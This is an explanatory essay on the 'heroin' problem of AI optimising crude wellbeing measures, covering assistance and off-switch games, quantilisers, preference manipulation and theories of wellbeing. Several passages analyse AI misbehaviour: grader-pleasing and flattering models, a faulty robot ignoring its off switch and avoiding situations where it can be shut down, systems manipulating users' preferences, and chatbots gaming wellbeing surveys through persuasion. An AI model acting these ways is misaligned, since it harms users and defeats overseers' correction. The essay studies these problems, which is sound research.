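OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. The new version makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and names care and human agency among its five values. Under it, models should serve what people value and treat their instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of that. The word "ordinarily" allows for exceptions such as the case in the fable. If a user asked a model to make them as happy as possible and the model took this as a request for opiates, it would have missed what the user valued.

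Neither document contains anything like a count of smiles. Twenty years ago Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about how a network could learn to recognise a happy face. Developers can now write a paragraph about dependence and expect a model to discuss it intelligently. The fable is therefore out of date as an account of how people would tell a machine what happiness is.

But a paragraph can't adjust a model's internal numbers, so training has to turn it into something that can. One method is constitutional AI, which Sermanet and colleagues describe as the basis of their own approach. A language model criticises and rewrites draft answers using a list of principles, producing examples of better and worse answers without asking people to compare them. Training then makes the better answers more likely. Other methods use ratings from people, or automatic checks of whether a task succeeded. All these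 methods push the model towards whatever receives the higher score, and the score comes from a person or system with a limited view.

Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot every evening. One possible reply comforts him and invites him to come back tomorrow. Another comforts him a little less but encourages him to ring his sister. A judge that sees only the conversation may give the first reply 8 out of 10 and the second 7, because he sounds happier after the first. If the judge could see the next six months, it might give them 4 and 9. Even if the judge and the chatbot both understand everything the constitution says about dependence, training on scores based only on the conversation would still make the first reply more common.

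Models trained on human writing no longer need a crude definition to understand what people want, but a crude measure can return later, through the scores that shape their behaviour. Developers have already seen signs of this. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users, and Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2026 that reinforcement learning without safety training made versions of a model side more with their grader. A judge that detects a drug's immediate relief but not the addiction a year later has the same flaw as the measure in the fable, even if its training included a lot of writing about heroin.

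## The view that the machine should not maximise a fixed measure at all

Some researchers accept the heroin argument in full and conclude that engineers should stop building machines that treat any score as final. Christiano reacted in roughly this way to the story of the endless bans. Stuart Russell has built a research programme on the same conclusion. He proposes a machine that aims to satisfy people's preferences but starts out unsure what they are. It learns them from what people do, including when they object.

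### A game in which only the person knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) turned this idea into a game, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a prior, a probability for each value θ might have, which it updates as it watches the person. Because the robot's reward depends on the true θ, it can gain by learning more about θ.

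The game also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In one of the team's examples, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot might then conclude that they strongly prefer paperclips and make 90, worth 45.9. If they make one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but the robot can infer that they want both and make 50 of each, worth 50. For similar reasons, someone dealing with a machine that might drug them should object early and clearly, even to a small dose that they wouldn't much mind.

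### Why the machine asks before giving the drug

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can take an action at once, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If the robot waits, a person can let it go ahead or switch it off. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the machine is deciding whether to give someone heroin. It has read about both the pleasure and the addiction, and estimates a 60% chance that the person would gain 50 points and a 40% chance that they would lose 40. If it acts at once, it expects a gain of 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 40 = 14 points. If it asks first, and the person knows which case is true, they will allow the drug in the good case and refuse it in the bad one. The expected gain is then 0.6 × 50 = 30 points, which is more than 14, so the machine asks.

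The table shows how this changes as the machine becomes more confident that the drug is good. In the last column, the person gives the wrong answer one time in 20.

| Machine's confidence | Acts at once | Asks, person never errs | Asks, person sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14 | 30 | 27.7 |
| 90% | 41 | 45 | 42.6 |
| 99% | 49.1 | 49.5 | 47.0 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 47.5 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. But the advantage shrinks to zero as the machine becomes certain, so when it is nearly certain, a slightly unreliable person is enough to make asking the worse choice. With the numbers in the table, the machine stops asking once it is more than about 94% confident.

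The machine should sometimes stop asking people. The team gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a machine might come to see adults in the same way. A machine that learned about heroin from an encyclopedia could also learn how badly people judge drugs, and might then give less weight to their refusals. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

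The machine also has to interpret the answer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a robot should infer from an action depends on how the person generally behaves. A patient's silence may mean consent if the patient usually complains about everything, but not if the patient never contradicts a doctor.

### A machine that is certain of the wrong thing

The machine has a reason to ask only if it is uncertain about whatever it has got wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which it isn't. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which. In one case in ten, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person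 advises. The person then loses 50 points one time in 20, or 2.5 on average, which is more than they can gain the rest of the time.

Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to lose by obeying it. If the programmers force the robot to obey, the person can get an average of 0.9 points. But the robot may then learn to avoid situations where anyone can press the switch.

The faulty robot was uncertain about θ throughout but certain about the sign. A machine could likewise be unsure which pleasures someone prefers while being certain that only pleasure matters. It might then ask people which drug they would like. Arbital's machine with the mistaken formula for human values began ignoring shouts of "stop!" for much the same reason. Carey concludes that a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and points out that nobody can do exact calculations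 with that much uncertainty.

### Assistance games in practice

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only in very small worlds, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes one set in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. An assistant has to help a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see.

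With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build little or nothing. It lost a point for each misplaced block, and early in training it misplaced most of them. The team did better by training a network to predict the person's actions and the rewards separately, then using those predictions to plan. A simulated person working with the resulting assistant needed 158 building actions instead of 200 and finished more of the house. Real players rated the assistant nearly as helpful as a human expert. In one case it built the walls too tall, but when the player broke a single block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

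This is the kind of learning from objections that Russell had in mind. Most chatbots instead learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains them to produce answers that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages a chatbot from asking what a user wants, because it rewards each answer separately. They propose training language models through assistance games instead, but this is still a research topic. A house is also an easy case, because the plan stays the same during building and the player can undo a mistake by breaking a block, whereas heroin can change what a person wants and its effects can't be undone so easily.

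### Choosing at random from the better actions

Another proposal keeps the crude measure but stops the machine from pushing it to its limit. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, called such a machine a quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantiliser starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

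Suppose that one in 10,000 ordinary actions resembles giving someone heroin, and that it has the highest score. A maximiser will certainly choose it. A quantiliser with q set to 1% picks at random from the top 100 actions, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it. With q at 10%, the chance falls to 1 in 1,000. Taylor proved more generally that the expected harm from a quantiliser is at most 1/q times the expected harm from picking an action straight from the base distribution. This guarantee holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

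This safeguard makes the machine perform less well. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10,000 actions will average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, but a random choice from the top 1% will average only about 2.7. A quantiliser also limits the chance of a rare breakthrough in the same way as the chance of a rare disaster. If one ordinary action in 10,000 is an excellent new treatment for depression, the machine will choose it at most 1% of the time.

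*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trustworthy heap would come from. In a pain clinic, perhaps one ordinary action in 100 involves an opioid. With q at 1%, every action in the top fraction could then involve an opioid, so quantilising would not limit the chance of choosing one. MIRI also warns that quantilisers do badly when they choose repeatedly. A machine with a 1% chance of choosing a drug each day has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in a year.

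Nobody seems to have built a general-purpose quantiliser. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, a researcher working on a similar idea called training one an open problem. But language model developers do use related methods. RLHF commonly includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. In another method, best-of-N, a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. If one answer in 10,000 recommends heroin and N is 100, there is only about a 1% chance that any of the 100 answers recommends it. But the chance grows with N, and the reward model may be least accurate on the strangest answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to subtract from each score a penalty that is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones.

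### Staying close to approved examples

Machines could also learn a narrower idea of happiness. Suppose people label a party, a walk with a friend and a good night's sleep as happiness, and a funeral and a toothache as not happiness. The simplest rule that fits is "whatever feels good", which also covers heroin, although none of the examples resembled it. A conservative concept is a rule that is still fairly simple but covers as little as possible beyond the approved examples. It might require that the person is healthy, that the feeling comes from something in their life, and that they can stop whenever they like.

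Such a rule excludes anything unlike the approved examples, so the programmers wouldn't need a list of bans. But if they included antidepressants among the examples, the rule would have to allow some drugs. The machine would then need to make finer distinctions, and a few examples might not settle them.

A machine can also be conservative about its methods, preferring familiar ways of reaching a goal. This might keep it from inventing a new molecule or operating on people's brains, but on its own it would be a poor defence against heroin, which is already familiar. The machine would also need a conservative idea of happiness. It could report any unusual step in a plan and let its users decide. Even then, a powerful search might find something harmful that these limits allow. Penalties on unusual answers apply this conservatism only loosely, since they measure how typical an answer is, not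 whether anyone has approved of something like it.

### A drug that changes what people want

An assistance game usually treats a person's preferences, θ, as fixed, but an addictive drug changes what people want. Suppose a machine misjudges someone and gives them heroin, and a month later they are asking for more every day. If the machine assumes that their preferences never change, it will count each request as evidence that they wanted heroin all along. If it allows for change but tries to satisfy whatever they want now, it can easily do so by continuing to supply heroin.

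Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which a person's reward function can change, partly because of what the machine does. In their main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and rates the first one at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each one after that at 100. If the AI stops, he returns to his earlier views. No policy is best by both the original and the converted Bob's standards, so the designers have to decide whose ratings count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, and all have serious flaws.

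The AI could use Bob's rating at each moment. Ten days of conspiracy theories would then total −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so the AI would convert him. Heroin would follow the same pattern for someone who hated the first dose and craved the rest. Alternatively, the AI could use Bob's ratings at the end. He would then rate all ten days at 100, including the first, which gives the AI even more reason to change him.

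Using Bob's initial preferences seems safer only if the AI learns them before he becomes a conspiracy theorist, since the original Bob rates the ten days at −1,000. If he is already one, the AI will keep him that way, and will convert him again if he later changes his mind by chance. By the same reasoning, an AI that first learned someone's preferences during an addiction would help them relapse. Early preferences can also be a bad guide for someone who isn't addicted. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

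Another option is to use the preferences people would have had without the AI. This protects someone who would never have tried heroin, but it does less for someone who would have become addicted anyway, because their later preferences would favour the drug. A stricter version satisfies people's preferences at each moment but forbids any policy that changes how those preferences develop. In most of the team's examples, this left the AI with nothing to do.

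The AI could also look only one step ahead. It would then leave Bob alone, because converting him loses 100 points at first. But a first dose of heroin may feel wonderful, which makes it more like clickbait, the team's example of something rewarding at first and harmful later. Looking further ahead can help in such cases, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations.

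Designers could instead choose one set of preferences as the correct one, such as those a person would have without certain biases. This requires an ethical judgement that can't be derived from the mathematics. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe influence that seems good or bad, depending on the story attached to them. For example, someone might hate their first week of physiotherapy but be glad of it from then on.

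In the last option, the AI acts only if every possible version of the person would prefer the result to the AI doing nothing. This rule lets the sober person veto heroin, but it also lets an addicted person veto treatment. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing may be the only policy every version of the person accepts.

They think there may be no neat solution, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one. Current systems still involve the choice. They liken recommendation systems trained on clicks to the option that uses people's ratings at each moment. Standard RLHF is closer to letting the person judge as they are at the end, since raters look back at an answer after it has affected them.

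Later work has mostly made the question more precise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that only some changes in people's moral preferences should count, and that developers need to understand what caused a change to tell whether it should. For example, a new preference probably deserves more weight than the old one if someone stops wanting opioids after reading about addiction, but less if they start wanting opioids after a month of taking them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form some preferences by using an AI system, so the system helps produce the signals it is supposed to follow.

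### Removing the incentive to influence people

Designers who can't say which preferences a machine should encourage might still be able to remove its incentive to change them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call something "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate harmfully. People's preferences are a typical case. In their method, the designers choose a default course of action and estimate how the preferences would develop under it. The machine then scores every plan as if the preferences had developed that way, regardless of the plan's actual effect on them.

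In Bob's case, the default is to show him nothing. The AI would score each conspiracy theory at −100, because that is how he would have rated it if nobody had converted him. It therefore gains nothing by converting him.

The team tested the method on a simulated robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but someone is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent trained with the new method takes the long path, because it scores the short one as if the person were still there. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent detects this and takes the short path.

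The method worked less well in a simulation of recommended articles. It slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, without meaningfully reducing accuracy. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if accidental effects are unlikely to do harm.

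Opioids fail this condition because a patient given morphine after surgery can become addicted even if the machine isn't trying to create a craving. The method also doesn't solve the original heroin problem if the machine's measure is pleasure. It stops the machine from scoring higher by changing what people want, but heroin still produces pleasure directly. The designers would have to treat the part of the brain that produces pleasure as delicate too, but then the machine couldn't count any change there as a benefit and would have little reason to treat depression.

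These experiments used small simulations. *MONA* (2025), a later paper by Farquhar and others, proposes a method for systems that plan over many steps. Training rewards each step separately, so the system doesn't learn to take a step just to raise its later scores. An overseer scores each step by judging whether it is a good idea in the long run. A chatbot trained this way would get no extra reward tomorrow for making a lonely man dependent on it today. An overseer who understood addiction would give the first dose of heroin a low score, however much the patient enjoyed it. The overseer would still need a sound idea of what makes a person's life go well.

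## Whether human wellbeing can be defined and measured well enough

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it, and heroin counts as much better for people under some of their answers than under others. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) divides the answers into three groups. Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire theorists hold that it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

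A designer who chose the right theory of wellbeing would still have to measure it. If friendship is part of wellbeing and the machine measures friendship by counting text messages, it will increase the number of messages, whether or not friendships improve.

### Pleasure and the experience machine

Hedonism seems to make the designer's job easy, because only pleasure and pain count. Under hedonism, ordinary heroin is bad for someone if addiction causes more pain over a lifetime than the drug gives pleasure. But this objection applies only to the drug's side effects. If a chemist removed them, someone could feel intense pleasure every day of a long life. Hedonism implies that this would be close to the best possible life for that person, and that a machine that arranged it would have a correct model of wellbeing.

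Many philosophers have thought this conclusion absurd, largely because of a thought experiment in Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Nozick imagines neuropsychologists who can give people any experience they want by stimulating their brains. Someone floating in a tank would think they were writing a great novel or making a friend. In a version from 1989, people enter the machine for life and forget having done so. Everyone else can enter one too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. If we would refuse to enter even though life in the tank would feel better, we seem to care about something besides how life feels.

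What people care about might differ from what is good for them, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Most people care about living in the real world, and the best explanation may be that contact with reality is good for them.

Hedonists reply that there are better explanations. People may worry that the machine will break down, although Nozick's description rules this out. They may be thinking of their duty to their children, but that is a moral reason to stay and doesn't show that staying is better for them. They may also have a status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Because these explanations make different predictions, researchers have tested some of them.

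### What people say they would choose

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question. He asked students to imagine a stranger telling them that, by mistake, they had spent their whole lives so far in an experience machine. They could go back to reality, or stay and forget the conversation.

Each version of the story went to 24 students. Only 13% chose reality when it meant a maximum-security prison, and 50% chose it when it meant life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. When the stranger said nothing about their real life, 54% chose it, The Chronicle of Higher Education reported. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. The groups were small, so the difference between 50% and 54% is one student.

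De Brigard's story is also biased, because it makes the machine the familiar option. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to find a version that favoured neither side. When given a scenario close to Nozick's original, 66 of 79 students (84%) preferred reality. Weijers then described a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. Boris now had to choose one for good. Of 77 students, 55% thought the machine would be best for him.

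This result supports hedonism less than it seems to. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) points out that someone can think reality matters but that a large amount of pleasure matters more. When Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, 73 of 81 people recruited online chose reality. The survey had no option for saying that the two lives were equally good, but only one of the 73 explained that it made no difference.

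Most people therefore seem to give reality some weight, but Rowland's question can't measure how much. When both lives are equally pleasant, people lose no pleasure by choosing the real one, so even someone who is 99% sure that hedonism is true should choose the real life in case hedonism is false.

The closest comparison with a drug comes from a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. When offered a machine that would make almost all their experiences pleasant for the rest of their lives, 29% of people said they would accept. In another group, 53% said they would accept a daily pill with the same effect and no long-term harm to health. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the pill raises a different question from the machine. Someone taking it would still have real friends and a real job, but their feelings would no longer suit what was happening to them, so they might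 feel wonderful at a funeral.

Heroin also leaves a person in the real world, so the pill is the better comparison. An AI that read this study could reasonably conclude that about half of people would accept permanent bliss from a drug, but not that they would accept heroin, because Hindriks and Douven described a pill that doesn't harm health.

Later surveys suggest that much of the resistance to the experience machine comes from attachment to other people. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked 140 American adults about a machine that would give them convincing copies of everyone they loved, and 42% thought they should accept. Another 101 people were given a scenario in which their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68% thought they should accept. In the first group, people who had felt depressed more often were more likely to accept.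 Weijers warned that this could be a chance finding, because he had tested many possible influences. If it holds up, the people a happiness machine is most meant to help would also be the most willing to give up reality.

Across all these studies, the proportion choosing the machine ranges from 10% to 87%, depending on the alternative and where the person starts. Nobody could work out from these results how many points of pleasure a real friendship is worth.

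### A drug that creates its own demand

A desire theorist can easily explain why the experience machine would be bad for most people. Most people want friends, and in the machine they would only seem to have them. But a desire theorist has more trouble with a drug that Parfit describes.

Someone injects you with a drug, and you then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire isn't unpleasant at first, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You have a free supply for life, and the injections are neither pleasant nor painful. The rest of your life goes on as before.

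Parfit describes a drug that you don't enjoy but strongly desire every morning, and always get. If wellbeing is the sum of a person's satisfied desires, with stronger desires counting for more, this drug makes your life much better. At 10 points a dose, you would gain 3,650 points a year. Parfit thinks hardly anyone would accept this conclusion. A machine that maximised satisfied desires wouldn't need a drug that causes euphoria, as heroin does. It could give people any strong desire that was easy to satisfy, then satisfy it every morning.

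Parfit responds by counting only global preferences, which are about a person's life as a whole or some large part of it. Most people would rather not spend their lives addicted, even with a guaranteed supply, so satisfying the daily craving adds nothing to their wellbeing. Most would also reject a life on heroin. But someone who had thought carefully might still prefer a short, ecstatic life, and the theory would then imply that heroin was good for them.

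The repaired theory is more plausible but harder to measure. A machine can count how often someone asks for a drug, but to learn which of two whole lives they would prefer, it has to ask them about lives they haven't lived. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, note that people are poor at predicting how much they will like a future situation, and suggest letting them experience possible futures in virtual reality before judging them. This might work well for a new town centre but would work badly for heroin, since an hour's trial would include the pleasure and leave out the ten years that follow. The drug might also change a person's global preferences, which brings back the problem Carroll and colleagues found with Bob.

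### A list of good things

Objective lists handle both drugs more easily. Parfit's examples of things that might be good for people include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his examples of bad things include being deceived and losing one's liberty. On such a list, heroin offers pleasure at best and damages most of the other goods. The experience machine fails too, because the person in the tank only seems to have made friends or written a novel.

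Someone has to decide what belongs on a list of the elements of wellbeing, and researchers have produced several such lists. PERMA has five elements: positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. Another list, by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, has six: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character, relationships, and financial security. PERMA leaves out health, character and money, and VanderWeele's list doesn't include achievement as a separate element. Both include relationships, so a hermit who is perfectly content alone would score badly on that element, and an AI trying to raise the score would have a reason to send the hermit visitors.

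The list also needs weights, and some weights would make the machine choose heroin again. Suppose someone scores 4 out of 10 for positive emotions and 6 for each of PERMA's other elements, and heroin would raise the 4 to 10 and lower each 6 to 2. With equal weights, heroin would lower the average from 5.6 to 3.6, so the machine would not give it to the person. But if positive emotions have a weight of w and the other elements share the rest, the score is 6 − 2w without heroin and 2 + 8w with it. Heroin gives the higher score whenever w is more than 40%. It is not unusual to think that feeling good is half of a good life, and a machine whose designers chose that weight would give this person heroin.

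Designers could instead set minimum levels. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes wellbeing measures for judging AI systems, with safeguards so that a gain in one part of life can't hide a serious loss in another. A rule that no element may fall below 4 would exclude heroin in the example above, whatever the weights. It might also stop someone from leaving a stressful job to recover from depression, if their achievement score dropped to 3 for six months. The minimum would have to allow for temporary losses, and an AI could then try to pass off a permanent loss as a temporary one.

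Parfit was drawn to a compromise in which pleasure may be worthless without something worth enjoying, and knowledge and love may be worthless without any pleasure in them. One simple way to model this is to multiply the score for pleasure by the score for everything else, instead of adding them. The person in the example then scores 4 × 6 = 24 without heroin and 10 × 2 = 20 with it. If the drug destroyed everything else, the score would be zero however good it felt. The formula gives the right result for heroin, but it is only an illustration, and we don't have such numbers for real lives.

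### Faces, brains and questionnaires

All these theories need evidence about actual people, and the table lists the main ways of getting it. In each case, the score can be raised without improving the person's life.

| Instrument | What it records | A cheap way to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Smiles | Movements of the face | Tickle people, or fix their faces in a smile |
| Brain chemistry | Activity linked with pleasure or desire | Drugs or electrodes |
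| Mood reports during the day | How people say they feel at that moment | Drugs, or asking only at good moments |
| Life-satisfaction scales | How people judge their lives overall | Lower their expectations, or ask after good news |
| Questionnaires about several parts of life | What people believe about their friendships, work and purpose | Persuade them that all is well |

Even smiles are a better measure of wellbeing than the old thought experiments suggest. Rats and human babies both lick their lips when they taste sugar water and gape when they taste something bitter. Hungry rats lick their lips more at a sweet taste than full ones do, just as people enjoy food more when they are hungry. Neuroscientists can use lip-licking as evidence of pleasure because they aren't trying to produce as much of it as possible. If they were, they would soon find a quicker way to produce it than sugar,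 and it would no longer be reliable evidence of pleasure.

Governments mostly measure the wellbeing of whole populations by asking people. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) first published guidelines for national statistics offices in 2013. The guidelines distinguish people's judgements of their lives from their feelings and from their sense that life is worthwhile. In the main question, people rate how satisfied they are with their lives from 0 to 10. The guidelines recommend putting this question early in the survey, because earlier questions can influence the answer. A machine that ran the survey could use this effect to raise the scores, by first asking people to recall their happiest memories.

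Psychologists also use the Satisfaction with Life Scale, on which people rate how far they agree with five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal." A person can move closer to their ideal by improving their life or by giving up on the ideal. The score doesn't show which of these happened, and giving up an unreachable ideal is sometimes good for a person.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman preferred to measure wellbeing by adding up people's feelings from moment to moment, because memory is unreliable. People tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. A machine scored on what people remember can raise its score a lot by arranging a pleasant ending. Momentary reports avoid this problem, but a drug will raise those too if it works for as long as people are answering the questions.

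Questionnaires with several parts are harder to satisfy with a single drug. Aliman and Kester argue that fixing people's faces in a smile, or putting electrodes in their pleasure centres, could not plausibly meet a standard like PERMA. This seems right for a crude electrode, which would leave a person with no sense of achievement and nobody to love. But someone inside Nozick's experience machine would score extremely well, because they would sincerely report that they felt loved, found their work meaningful and had just finished writing a great novel.

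A questionnaire can therefore turn an objective list of what makes a life go well back into a record of how people's lives seem to them. Designers need other evidence to find out whether the friends people report actually exist. Ruan and colleagues combine people's own answers with records of behaviour and other data about their circumstances. This is more expensive to collect, but a dishonest AI would have to fake more evidence.

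### Whether heroin would come top

People who take heroin regularly develop tolerance, so the same dose has less effect. If they stop, they go through withdrawal. How much this lowers heroin's score depends on the period the measure covers.

Suppose heroin improves someone's mood by 12 points on the first day. The benefit shrinks by a point a day until day 16, when their mood is 3 points lower than before they started, and it stays there. Treating their depression does nothing for 20 days and then improves their mood by 4 points a day. The numbers are invented, but the pattern of a quick gain followed by a lasting loss is familiar.

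| Measure | Heroin | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Total mood, first week | 63 | 0 |
| Total mood, first 30 days | 30 | 40 |
| Total mood, first year | −975 | 1,380 |
| Best day of the year | 12 | 4 |
| Mood on the last day of the year | −3 | 4 |

Heroin gives the higher total mood until day 28, and treatment overtakes it on day 29. A machine scored on weekly totals would therefore start with heroin, while one scored on yearly totals would treat the depression. If only the best day counted, heroin would score higher over any period. If only the last day counted, the machine could score higher than either column by treating the depression all year and giving the person heroin on the final morning.

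Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky in 2003 that an intelligent machine would foresee the long-term effects. This reply therefore works only if the measure of wellbeing covers a long enough period.

Measuring over a longer period doesn't settle the matter, because it also gives the machine a reason to look for a better drug. A steady supply would prevent withdrawal but not tolerance. But a milder drug that improved people's mood by 5 points every day, without their ever growing used to it, would score 1,825 over the year, more than the treatment. A hedonist might welcome this, but anyone who thinks that feelings should have something to do with a person's life would object. Hindriks and Douven's survey suggests that people would divide about evenly.

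The result also depends on whether the machine measures pleasure or desire, which are partly separate in the brain. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* summarises research, much of it by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, that distinguishes liking something from wanting it. Wanting depends on dopamine, but liking can occur without it. Patients with Parkinson's disease have lost many of the brain cells that produce dopamine, but they enjoy chocolate milk as much as other people. Mice with raised dopamine work harder for sweet food but show no more sign of enjoying it.

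On this evidence, the Maverick Nanny's dopamine drip would mainly make people want things. Heroin would better suit the AI's goal of making people happy, because it acts on the brain's opioid system, which does affect liking.

Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson have argued that, with repeated use, an addictive drug can produce stronger and stronger wanting while the pleasure stays the same or fades. A long-term addict then begins to resemble the person in Parfit's story, who gets a dose every morning because they want it and not because they enjoy it. A measure of pleasure would show heroin becoming less valuable to this person, while a measure of how urgently they asked for it would show the opposite.

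*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* concludes that people want more than pleasure, so programming an AI to maximise pleasure won't make it safe. The conclusion may be true, but the experiments give it only limited support. Addicts want things that are bad for them, so people wanting something besides pleasure doesn't show that having it would be good for them. One reader also objected that the machine could stimulate wanting as well as liking.

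### Training assistants on long-term wellbeing

Until recently, it was mostly philosophers and statisticians who asked whether wellbeing could be defined and measured. Now that many people ask chatbots for advice about their lives, some researchers want developers to train chatbots on wellbeing directly. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) made this case in *Position*, at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that training on people's immediate preferences works well for computer code but badly for advice about a marriage. They want every provider to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing.

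Anderson and colleagues use "wellbeing" to mean how far a conversation supports a person's life over a longer period, beyond improving their mood. They claim only that immediate satisfaction is an incomplete and sometimes misleading guide to wellbeing. For example, a woman in labour may be in great pain and extremely happy, and a smoker may enjoy each cigarette but despise the habit. They don't commit to one philosophical theory, and a hedonist could accept their claim as readily as anyone else.

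Developers would have to make three choices that current training settles by default. The first is when to measure wellbeing, since a user may be grateful for an answer today and regret following it months later. The second is whose wellbeing counts, since advice that pleases the user may hurt a partner or a child. The third is how the assistant should behave. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose among a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks problems through with them, and a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to explain its objections briefly, and the user could always overrule it.

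One example is a user who keeps asking an AI for reassurance about a person they are attracted to. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer the first time. After weeks of such answers, the user may have put off accepting that the other person isn't interested. Someone who rates each answer separately would not notice the problem.

Anderson and colleagues describe several ways to train for the longer period. The one that needs the fewest resources is to score each answer for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the user live with uncertainty or see another person's point of view. Another, which needs more, is to train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and use its predictions as the score. The one that needs the most is to wait, ask people what happened, and reward conversations that left them with less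 regret or a clearer understanding of their situation.

They admit that the first method needs testing against real outcomes, and that the second doesn't remove the need to say what a good outcome is. Reward shaping can speed up learning by spreading a distant reward over the earlier steps of a conversation, without changing which behaviour scores best overall. If the distant reward is for the wrong thing, the system will learn that faster too.

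Each of these measures is better than a rating given on the spot, but a chatbot could still improve its score without helping people. It could learn to include a sentence about the other person's point of view in every answer, whether or not it helped. It could reduce regret by giving better advice, but also by persuading people afterwards that their choices had been right. It could help people make progress towards their goals by talking them into easier ones. Persuasion is the chatbot's equivalent of heroin because it can change people's survey answers without changing much else.

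Missing answers are another weakness. Suppose 100 people get advice and 80 of them reply to a survey a year later, rating their lives at 7 on average. The other 20 are too unwell to reply and would have said 3. The true average is 6.2, but the developers see 7. The average might even go up if the advice made some of the least happy people so much worse off that they stopped replying. This would inflate the results for heroin more than for most things, because users who died couldn't reply.

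Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that follow-up surveys can be sparse, biased and a threat to privacy. They reply that developers already train on measures, such as how much people use a product, whose long-term effects nobody checks. They also suggest using the surveys only for evaluation at first, and for training once researchers have shown that they work. That order makes sense, because a survey is more trustworthy while no system is learning to do well on it. Developers might do better to keep at least one good measure out of training permanently, so they can tell whether the others have stopped working.

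Some critics object that any such mode would impose someone's values on users. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see its reasons and be free to leave, but accept that defaults and labels would still influence people. The freedom to leave also limits the damage from a bad measure. The machine in the fable gives people heroin whether or not they agree, whereas a user who dislikes the coach can go back to the concierge. This protection is weaker for someone who depends on the coach.

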